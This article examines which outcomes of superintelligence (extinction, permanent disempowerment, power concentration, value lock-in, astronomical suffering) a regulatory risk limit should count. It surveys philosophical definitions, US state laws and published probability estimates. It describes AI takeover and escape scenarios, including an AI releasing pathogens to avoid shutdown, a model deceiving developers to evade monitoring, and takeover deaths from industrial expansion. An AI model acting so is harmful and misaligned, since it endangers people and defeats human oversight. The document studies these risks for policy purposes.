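# Which Bad Outcomes Should Count Against a Risk Limit for Superintelligence

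## What is a risk budget for superintelligence, and why must it name its outcomes?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, persuasion, hacking and political strategy. Many leading AI companies have said they intend to build it within the coming decade. A number of prominent AI researchers think it could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans, and some of them want governments to ban its development until the risk is acceptably low.

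A prohibition of that kind is designed to end, so someone must eventually judge whether the danger has become small enough. That judgment depends on which disasters count. Everyone counts human extinction, but people agree far less about whether to count a future in which humanity survives without any power, or one in which a single person rules the planet permanently.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

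The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, launched a prominent call for such a prohibition, the Statement on Superintelligence, on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports building it.

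A short preamble lists the reasons for the ban, which are economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, and "potential human extinction". The conditions for lifting the ban are much less detailed. They require only that superintelligence be developed "safely" and "controllably", with a public mandate. "Controllably" rules out a system that escapes its operators, but not obviously one that obeys them perfectly while they use it to rule everyone else. Whether "safely" rules out that case depends on what the reader takes safety to mean. Neither the preamble nor the conditions mention the permanent fixing of one set of values or suffering on an astronomical scale.

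The signatories had different dangers in mind. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), includes some of their comments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of a technology with "a significant chance to cause human extinction". Bengio asked for systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use", where misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The historian Yuval Noah Harari feared for "the very operating system of human civilization". A coalition can accommodate these differences, but a regulator deciding whether to end the ban has to know which dangers count, because a system that is unlikely to cause extinction may still harm people in the ways Bengio described.

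One signatory, thezvi, comes closer to a working rule in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, naming two outcomes and setting a limit in words. The blogger wants nobody to build superintelligence until the risk that everyone dies and the risk that humanity loses control over the future are both very low, though "Not zero".

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the Statement partly because its signatories had left all such detail open. He thought any concrete version would be unpleasant to sign, and a ban "until proven safe" troubled him more than a permanent one because he could not see how research would continue under it. thezvi replied that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He argued that developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that some level has to be acceptable because never building the technology also has large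 downsides. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered Ball that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The comparison works for the ban itself but less well for the clause that lifts it, since opponents of child labour never had to say when the practice might resume.

### The parts of a risk budget

Residual risk is the probability of disaster that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. Developers may test a system, confine it, monitor it and keep a means of shutting it down, and some chance of disaster will be left over. A risk budget is a rule about how much may be left over, and it has three parts:

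- a list of the outcomes that count;
- a severity weight for each outcome, meaning how bad it is relative to extinction, which has weight 1;
- a threshold, the number above which superintelligence would not be permitted.

The threshold can take two forms. A combined limit sets one threshold, T, on the weighted sum of all the outcomes' probabilities. The rule is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ≤ T, where p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, w₁ is its weight, and so on. Separate limits give each outcome its own threshold. European law already has a version of both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an acceptable residual risk both for each hazard and overall.

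The choice of which outcomes to count can decide whether a project may go ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.5%, the residual risk of extinction is 0.2%, and there is a further 0.6% chance that people survive but lose all influence over their future. If only extinction counts, the project may go ahead. If both outcomes count in full, the total is 0.8% and the project must stop, even though the engineering and the threshold are the same.

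A threshold also needs a baseline for comparison, which is what we should expect to happen if superintelligence stays prohibited. People would go on dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, and pandemics and nuclear war would still be possible. Someone who thinks the baseline is grim will tolerate a higher threshold than someone who thinks humanity can safely wait.

### Five candidate outcomes

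Extinction means the death of every human being, with no successors that humans chose to become. For example, an AI system might release several engineered pathogens at once to kill the only beings able to switch it off, and the last survivors would die in their shelters a few years later. The definition excludes the case where our descendants freely alter themselves over many centuries until no biologist would call them human.

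Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without anyone dying. For example, AI systems might run the farms, courts and armies while several billion people are fed, housed and entertained but can't change any important decision by voting, striking or revolting.

Extreme power concentration means that one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. A president might command AI systems that obey only him. Past rulers needed soldiers, police and clerks, who could refuse an order. This president would not need them, and he could use AI to watch every citizen at once.

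Value lock-in means that one set of values or institutions becomes impossible to revise for a very long time. This can happen without a tyrant. If the governments of 1800 had sincerely entrusted their laws, including those allowing slavery, to machines able to enforce them forever, every later generation would have lived under those laws, whatever it thought of them.

Astronomical suffering, often shortened to s-risk, is suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. In the standard picture, if software can feel pain, an economy spread over many star systems could run trillions of digital minds in misery, as labour or experimental subjects. The humans in charge might be comfortable and unaware of the suffering.

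Two broader categories overlap with these five. An AI takeover happens when AI systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power. It is a route to an outcome, which could be extinction or disempowerment with everyone alive. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large part of the expected value of humanity's future, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction would normally qualify, and so might any of the other four, depending on what one thinks makes the future valuable. Because the categories overlap, adding their probabilities would count some outcomes more than once.

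In these definitions, "permanent" means that the people affected have no realistic way back, not that the outcome lasts for all eternity, which nobody could check. A dictatorship that falls after forty years was a disaster, but it was not permanent, and neither is a loss of control that engineers reverse within a month. Judging permanence therefore requires a forecast, because on the day an AI system seizes power, an observer can see the seizure but can only estimate whether anyone will ever undo it. This difficulty doesn't arise for extinction. It hardly arises for astronomical suffering, where the test is scale and an episode that eventually ended would still count if it were vast enough. For the other three outcomes, a working budget would probably need a stand-in for permanence, such as a minimum number of years or a list of the means of recovery that must have failed.

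### A number needs an event

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. They say that whoever sets a threshold must first decide which type of risk it covers, meaning which scenarios are in scope. Only then can they choose its level, which involves deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should matter, and how to deal with uncertainty.

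Older industries show why a risk limit must name its outcome. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues report a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit for American aircraft of one in 100,000 per hour, which is ten thousand times higher. The two figures need not conflict, because the first applies to "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" and the second is a fatality rate. In nuclear power, the same number applies to two different events. One in ten thousand per year is the American limit for damage to a reactor core, and also the level above which British regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable. A core can melt without killing anyone outside the plant, so a reactor that only just met the American limit could be far safer for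 its neighbours than one that only just met the British limit.

These industries mostly measure severity in deaths. Their regulators often plot the number of fatalities against the yearly frequency of accidents that deadly, and mark the region they will not tolerate. Extinction fits at the far end of such a chart, but a bloodless seizure of world power doesn't fit because its death toll is zero. Counting it requires a second measure of badness, which the severity weights provide.

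Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, risk thresholds inform companies' decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and a hard limit gives companies a reason to produce estimates just under it. They suggest using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. This is a reason not to treat a risk budget as a mechanical test, but developers still need to list the bad outcomes it covers, because they can't identify dangerous capabilities without knowing what harm those capabilities could cause.

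A famous precedent for limiting the risk of ending the world comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, about the fear that the first atomic bomb might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air and the oceans. In the passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had exceeded "approximately three in one million", and the calculated chance was slightly lower. That is a complete risk budget with a single outcome on its list. Compton also judged extinction to be worse than tyranny, telling Buck it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

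Later sources have changed the figure. The science journalist Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gave Compton's odds as slightly less than one in three million, which inverts Buck's three in a million and makes the risk nine times smaller. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats this version. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. There may never have been a real estimate behind any of these. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), the science writer Philip Ball wondered how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the idea of odds, saying "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities;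 it is simply impossible." A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists explained that heated air always loses more energy to radiation than fusion could supply.

Engels and three colleagues at MIT, including Tegmark, use the term "Compton constant" for the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate it before they release a superintelligence, as Compton is supposed to have made his own calculation before the bomb test.

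The analogy encourages people to calculate the risk, but the two events differ. Ignition of the atmosphere would have killed everyone at once. An AI system that escapes control might do the same, or leave people alive but powerless, or do great damage before somebody shuts it down. Press coverage adds to the confusion. The Guardian reported that Tegmark had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an "existential threat", but a few lines later it described the Compton constant in terms of escape from control. Compton's limit for atmospheric ignition cannot simply be applied to loss of control. Even a Compton constant of zero would not rule out every bad outcome, because it would not count harm done by a dictator whose AI systems always obey him.

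The constant also does not specify how often the risk recurs. Engels and colleagues define it for a single instance of oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one, and note that such instances may recur regularly. If each carries the same independent probability p of permanent loss of control, and they occur at intervals of τ, the chance that humans are still in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). (The exponent in the paper has a minus sign, evidently a slip, since the chance would then grow with time.) With a 1% risk from each new system and two new systems a year, humanity's chance of keeping control falls to one half after about 34 years. At 10% per system, it takes a little over three years. Aviation and nuclear regulators address this by setting limits "per flight-hour" or "per year". For an outcome that nobody can reverse, the total risk over all the years matters,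 so the threshold for a single system would have to be far lower than the total that people are willing to bear.

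## Which outcomes do existing definitions and rules already count?

A regulator writing a risk budget could take its list of outcomes from existing definitions. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about what makes a catastrophe "existential", and they mostly care about how much of the future we would lose. Since 2025, three American states have written a definition of "catastrophic risk" into law, based on deaths, injuries and property damage.

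### Loss of potential

The most cited definition of existential risk is probably the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. In 2013 he described it as a risk that threatens either the early extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He didn't list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential, and he used "humanity" as shorthand for roughly all intelligent life that began on Earth. Greaves (2023) treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of candidate definitions.

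Both definitions cover much more than extinction. A permanent dictatorship or permanent disempowerment would also count if it destroyed enough potential. But neither definition includes a way to measure potential, and Greaves found that the obvious ways don't work.

Potential could mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading on a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Because it could be overthrown, the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. On this reading, humanity has lost no potential, even though this is obviously the kind of disaster Bostrom and Ord had in mind. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible from now on. This reading fails too, since we fear a locked-in dictatorship because we do not expect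 humanity to act wisely under it.

Greaves concludes that potential has to mean expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape then counts as a disaster, because nearly all the probability has moved to bad futures. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had already defined an existential catastrophe in 2015 as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves adds "of the future of humanity" to exclude the happiness of any distant alien civilisation that our fate would not affect.

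### Greaves's candidate definitions

She begins with the simplest candidate, human extinction, and finds two faults in it. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. And the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be bad if our descendants slowly evolve into something else. She therefore revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

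The improved definition would not count an event in which intelligent, sentient AI systems killed every human being, because Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life would still exist. Greaves accepts something close to this. She writes that replacement by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, and that even a takeover by non-sentient AI might not be one if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. A risk limit meant to protect the people now alive will need stricter wording, such as a condition that humans chose to become the successors.

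She also finds a definition based on extinction too narrow. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level forever. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. To include such cases, she counts any event about as bad as extinction or worse. This assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some philosophers dispute.

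An event's badness can mean the harm it turns out to do or the harm we should expect from it. If a definition of existential catastrophe counts only actual harm, nobody can apply it in time, because nobody can yet know whether a new regime will last. The definition would also include acts that seem harmless. Helping a stranger across the road may slightly change who is born later, and if one of those people became a permanent world dictator a century on, your help would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not troubling, since nobody could have foreseen it. But a regulator has to decide before anything has happened, so it can only use expected harm.

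Her definition in terms of expected value can be put as an inequality. Let V be the expected value of the future on present evidence, V_C its expected value if some event C took place, and V_X its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_C > α(V − V_X).

The left side is the expected loss from the event. The bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction, which Greaves uses to measure the value of humanity's future. The fraction α, which is less than 1, sets how large the first loss must be relative to the second for the event to count. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable, and she thinks some arbitrariness is appropriate because the concept is vague.

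If we divide both sides by the cost of extinction, the left side becomes the cost of the event relative to extinction. That is what a risk budget calls a severity weight, so α works as a minimum weight for getting onto the list. Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Let V be 100 and V_X be 0:

| Event | Expected value afterwards | Cost relative to extinction | Counts at α = 50%? | Counts at α = 90%? |
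|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable disempowerment | 60 | 0.4 | No | No |
| Harsh world dictatorship | 30 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suffering on a vast scale | −200 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

A cut-off like this is a crude way to set a risk limit. With α at 50%, a 10% chance of comfortable disempowerment would not count at all, while a 0.1% chance of the dictatorship would, even though the disempowerment would contribute 4 percentage points to a weighted sum and the dictatorship only 0.07. Greaves was defining a term rather than designing a limit, and a regulator who used her definition to list the outcomes that count would have to decide how to treat those just below the cut-off.

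The inequality also depends on which probabilities are used. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which measure how likely something is given the evidence an evaluator has at a particular time. Two regulators with different evidence could therefore classify the same event differently. To work out V_C, she would have the evaluator use counterfactual imaging, which means imagining the event being brought about and tracing its effects. Under the more familiar method, updating on the news that the event has happened, merely discovering a hidden, permanent dictatorship would itself count as a catastrophe. She also considers objective chances, of the kind John F. Kennedy had in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". She has reservations about these because nobody has settled which level of scientific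 description should supply them.

The expected-value definition can also count missed opportunities, which matters for a ban on superintelligence. If humanity has a fair chance of a wonderful future and a fair chance of a mediocre one, anything that guarantees the mediocre future can remove a large fraction of expected value. Greaves lists friendly advanced AI among the possible examples of what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that raises expected value about as much as a catastrophe would lower it. Someone with high enough hopes for the technology could therefore regard a permanent ban as an existential catastrophe. The definition can avoid this result by counting only things that happen, and not failures to happen, a restriction Greaves finds natural but optional. A risk budget handles missed opportunities more openly, through its baseline.

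The other feature is that the loss need not be permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them tortured throughout their lives, after which everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the episode would count as an existential catastrophe. Because she considers this case unrealistic, she suggests that we might want to exclude such cases by requiring permanence. Bostrom's definition already requires it and Ord intended his to, so neither would count vast but brief suffering.

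### Three endpoints

Expected value is hard to calculate, and people disagree about what is valuable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer something closer to a checklist. They distinguish three ways in which AI could bring about a permanent disaster:

- human extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains;
- irreversible civilizational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization;
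- permanent human disempowerment, which could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous.

The five candidate outcomes do not include the collapse of civilization, which could follow from superintelligence if, for example, AI-driven wars destroyed industry and the knowledge needed to restore it. The collapse would count as reversible if the survivors had enough capacity for a viable future of some kind, even if they never rebuilt today's institutions. Leaving collapse out of the budget would mean accepting a world of scattered survivors with no prospect of recovery.

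Sienicki and Sienicki define the overall existential event as the occurrence of at least one of the three endpoints. Their probabilities have to refer to the same starting event and the same period before anyone combines them. Even then, multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint does not generally give the chance of avoiding all three, because the endpoints may not be independent. The two also separate disasters that pass through a worldwide catastrophe from those that do not. If C is such a catastrophe and E is the existential event, the total risk is

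P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term covers cases in which decisions gradually pass to machines and nothing ever visibly goes wrong. An analyst who estimates only the chance of a great AI disaster and the chance that humanity fails to recover from it implicitly assumes the second term is zero.

They set a demanding standard for permanence. A society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, so they want an explanation of why recovery has become impossible. This is a reason not to use a minimum number of years as a proxy for permanence, although a regulator may have no better measure.

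Their scheme handles disempowerment by AI systems more easily than disempowerment by other people. They describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but don't specify how influence is distributed among individuals. If a single ruler commanded every AI system on Earth, a human would still be in charge, and two assessors could reasonably place humanity at opposite ends of the scale. Their paper does include people's harmful use of AI, but as a route to the endpoints.

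### Deaths and damage in state law

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in causing more than one billion dollars of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident", and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

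- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The law excludes three kinds of risk, among them any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government".

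New York and Illinois have followed California closely. The bill amending New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act repeats California's definition and its exclusions almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois bill's engrossed text, a version from before enactment, also excludes lawful federal activity (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

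These laws can cover extinction, since it involves more than 50 deaths. But they place it in the same category as an accident that kills 51 people, and nothing in the definition gives a developer a reason to treat it as worse. The deaths must also result from a single incident, a requirement that fits an engineered plague better than a slow decline.

Permanent disempowerment fits less well. A model that escapes its developer's control meets one of the three conditions on conduct, but the escape counts only if it also causes enough deaths, injuries or damage. An AI takeover without killing or injuring anyone might still qualify, because the theft of a few large data centres could easily exceed the billion-dollar threshold. Gradual disempowerment would almost certainly not qualify, since it involves no single incident and people may hand over their authority willingly.

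Extreme power concentration is the clearest gap in the definition. A general could seize a country using armed drones run by an AI system that obeys him perfectly, killing several hundred people. On a plain reading, the system would not have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted without human supervision, or evaded its user. The coup would therefore fall outside the definition despite the deaths, unless the general had secretly altered the system, which might count as evading its developer. If an elected leader gathered the same power through lawful federal acts, an explicit exclusion would apply.

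The definition does not mention value lock-in. Astronomical suffering would probably not count either, because the law concerns injury to "people", and the most likely victims would be digital minds, which no court is likely to recognise as people yet.

None of these transparency laws limits the probability of catastrophe. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies choose those thresholds themselves, so they may count more outcomes than the statute does, but they don't have to.

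Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Some reportable incidents involve no casualties. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring if its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such reports could give early warning of an AI takeover, but would be of little use after a successful one.

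From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the state law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's new AI office may recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

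State laws regulate models that companies are already building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, has drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs, monitor smaller ones and restrict research. The agreement sets its limits by the amount of computation used, and would make it illegal to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The three state laws begin to apply at 10²⁶, a hundred times as many.

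The only outcome the preamble names is human extinction, which it also describes as "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". Article I bans developing superintelligence by any means. As with the Statement on Superintelligence, the difficulty is in the conditions for ending the ban. Scher and colleagues variously say it should last until AI development can proceed without extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse by malicious actors, until developers can build superintelligence safely, or until "critical alignment challenges" are solved. These conditions differ, because solving alignment would not prevent misuse.

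Scher and colleagues acknowledge that AI used for surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression may enable "extreme concentrations of power", but they group this with economic disruption, war and terrorism as dangers that "humanity can probably survive". They consider permanent disempowerment by AI graver because it would plausibly lead to extinction. They do not discuss at length a future in which AI systems take over and keep people alive. Their argument for putting extinction first depends on treating survival as the test. Humanity could survive a permanent world dictatorship, but such a dictatorship could still be an existential catastrophe under the definitions of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves.

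Scher and colleagues give one number, writing that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". Any threshold they accepted would have to be below 10%, but they don't say how far below. They also concede that the agreement they propose would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries more.

### Who counts what

The table shows which of the five candidate outcomes each of the main definitions and rules counts. "Conditional" means that the outcome counts if the loss is large enough.

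| Text | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Extreme power concentration | Value lock-in | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2013) and Ord (2020): lost potential | Yes | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional, and only if the loss is permanent |
| Greaves: premature extinction | Yes, unless intelligent, sentient successors remain | No | No | No | No |
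| Greaves: lost expected value | Yes, unless successors make up the loss | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional, even if brief |
| Sienicki and Sienicki: three endpoints | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Only if humanity also loses its influence | Not named |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, as more than 50 deaths | Only with deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident | Mostly excluded | No | No |
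| Scher and colleagues: preamble of the draft treaty | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Greaves gives the clearest example of a human seizure of power that counts as an existential catastrophe, in which an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world. She includes it because most future people would live "in very low-welfare conditions". A regime that kept everyone healthy and entertained would therefore not count under her definition, unless the loss of self-government is in itself comparable to extinction. She allows for this, noting that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could also count.

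A legislature that wanted to count seizures of power would therefore have to write most of the wording itself. It could not simply delete the exclusion for lawful government activity, since governments have many legitimate uses for AI. It also could not rely on the word "unlawful", because a ruler who controls the legislature and courts can make his seizure of power legal.

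## How do the outcomes overlap, and how much does each add to the estimated risk?

A legislature that had settled its list of outcomes would next need a probability for each one, and it could not simply add them up. Suppose an AI system seizes power and everyone dies twenty years later. That history is both a takeover and an extinction. A dictator who programs his creed into the machines that enforce his laws has both concentrated power and locked in values. For any two outcomes A and B, the chance that at least one happens is

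P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and people who publish estimates of AI risk rarely give the last term.

### A tree of end states

The overlap disappears if each possible future goes into exactly one category. We can sort futures by asking four questions, in order, about the world at a fixed date long after superintelligence arrives:

1. Is any human alive, or any successor that humans chose to become? If not, the end state is *everyone dead*.
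2. Do AI systems that no human group controls hold effectively all power, with no realistic way back? If so, it is *AI rule*.
3. Does one person or a small group have lasting control over everyone else? If so, it is *rule by a few*.
4. Do many people share power, but under bad values that nobody can revise any more? If so, it is *fixed bad values*.

Every other future goes under *none of these*. The five probabilities must add up to 100%.

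The order of the questions decides where mixed cases go. A dictator with a creed belongs under rule by a few, because the question about rulers comes before the question about values. A regulator who thinks the creed makes matters worse can give the dictator's branch a higher severity weight. If the date for classifying outcomes is too early, a slow extinction will count as AI rule.

The "none of these" category includes some bad futures, such as one in which industry has collapsed for good and scattered tribes govern themselves. A regulator who wanted to count collapse, as Sienicki and Sienicki do, would have to add a question about it.

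Vast suffering has no branch of its own because it could occur on any of them. An AI that had killed everyone might create digital minds that suffer, and a free and prosperous democracy might do the same without realizing it. The total probability of vast suffering is the sum, over all five branches, of each branch's probability times the chance of vast suffering on that branch. Adding this total to the other four risks would double-count futures that have both vast suffering and one of those outcomes.

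### Christiano's estimates of 2023

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, published estimates in April 2023 that can be placed on this tree. He has since written about the danger in stronger terms, but he broke these estimates down in unusual detail. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI able to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
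| Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other causes |

Adding the three probabilities would give 88%, nearly twice the 46% chance that at least one of the three events happens. There is an 11% chance that both of the first two happen, meaning that a takeover kills most people. The chance of at least one of those two is therefore 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%.

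How much an outcome adds to the estimated risk depends on which outcomes a regulator already counts. If the regulator starts with mass death, the estimated risk is 20%. Takeovers that leave most people alive add 11 points, and the other kinds of irreversible damage add 15. Starting with takeover instead gives an estimate of 22%, and mass death then adds 9 points.

Christiano's categories don't match the tree exactly. His 20% is for the death of "most humans", meaning more than half, so it is an upper limit on extinction within the ten years. AI rule gets between 11% and 22%, where the lower figure counts only takeovers that most people survive. His other 15% includes "creating a permanent dystopia", unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy. He did not say how much of it belongs to rule by a few and how much to fixed bad values. The remaining 54% belongs to none of these outcomes.

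He warned readers not to rely on the figures. He said they had about half a significant figure, and he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems was closely related to his job. The breakdown is more useful for showing how the outcomes overlap than for estimating how likely each is.

### How many people would survive a takeover?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AI systems had seized effectively all power, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and about 50% of living people would die in expectation. He described the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

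His definitions are slightly unusual. He counts extinction only if it results from the takeover and happens within 300 years. If the AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their consent, he counts that person as dead. People who agree to have their brains scanned and run as software count as alive.

Most of the risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. AI systems that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, and everyone would die as a by-product unless the systems had some reason to prevent it. Greenblatt thinks a very weak reason could be enough, because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. The systems might care a little about humans, or they might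 trade with someone else who does, such as an alien civilisation.

He puts the chance of at least a small motive of this kind at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive fails to save people at 20%, because the AI systems are impatient, are competing with each other or never get round to it. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%. A stronger motive, which he gives a 30% chance, would reduce the 20% to about 15%. Some AI systems might also not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

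AI systems might also want to kill people. Humans feature heavily in AI training data, so a system could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt estimates a 4% chance that this causes extinction.

The takeover itself could also kill people. A weaker AI has more reason to kill, because it can't otherwise be confident of winning or staying in power. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

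The three chances of extinction (15%, 4% and 5%) add up to 24%. If we treat them as independent, the total is 22% (1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95). Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points (0.75 × 35%) and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

On the tree, a quarter of takeovers would then end in extinction and three quarters in AI rule. Combined with Christiano's 22% for takeover, this gives 5.5% for extinction by takeover and 16.5% for AI rule. Christiano and Greenblatt made their estimates separately, so the combination is only illustrative. But if Greenblatt is roughly right, a limit that counts only extinction leaves out most of the risk from takeover.

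The 85% is the most disputed input, and nobody has a way to measure the motives of systems that don't exist yet. One reader, replying to the notes, accepted much of the reasoning but gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI systems would care even a little. He argued that if developers had made an AI value living humans, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. He thought trade with aliens was the most plausible reason for keeping people alive, and gave it 5–10%. Replacing 85% with 15% in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%, and most takeovers then end in mass death.

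In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects an AI takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He doubts that billions could die as a by-product of industry while the rest survived, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and that deaths then rise very quickly. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

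Taking all futures together, including those without a takeover, Levin gives these chances:

- 29% that humanity dies out, or that a tiny remnant lives on in zoo-like conditions;
- 8% that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people;
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%.

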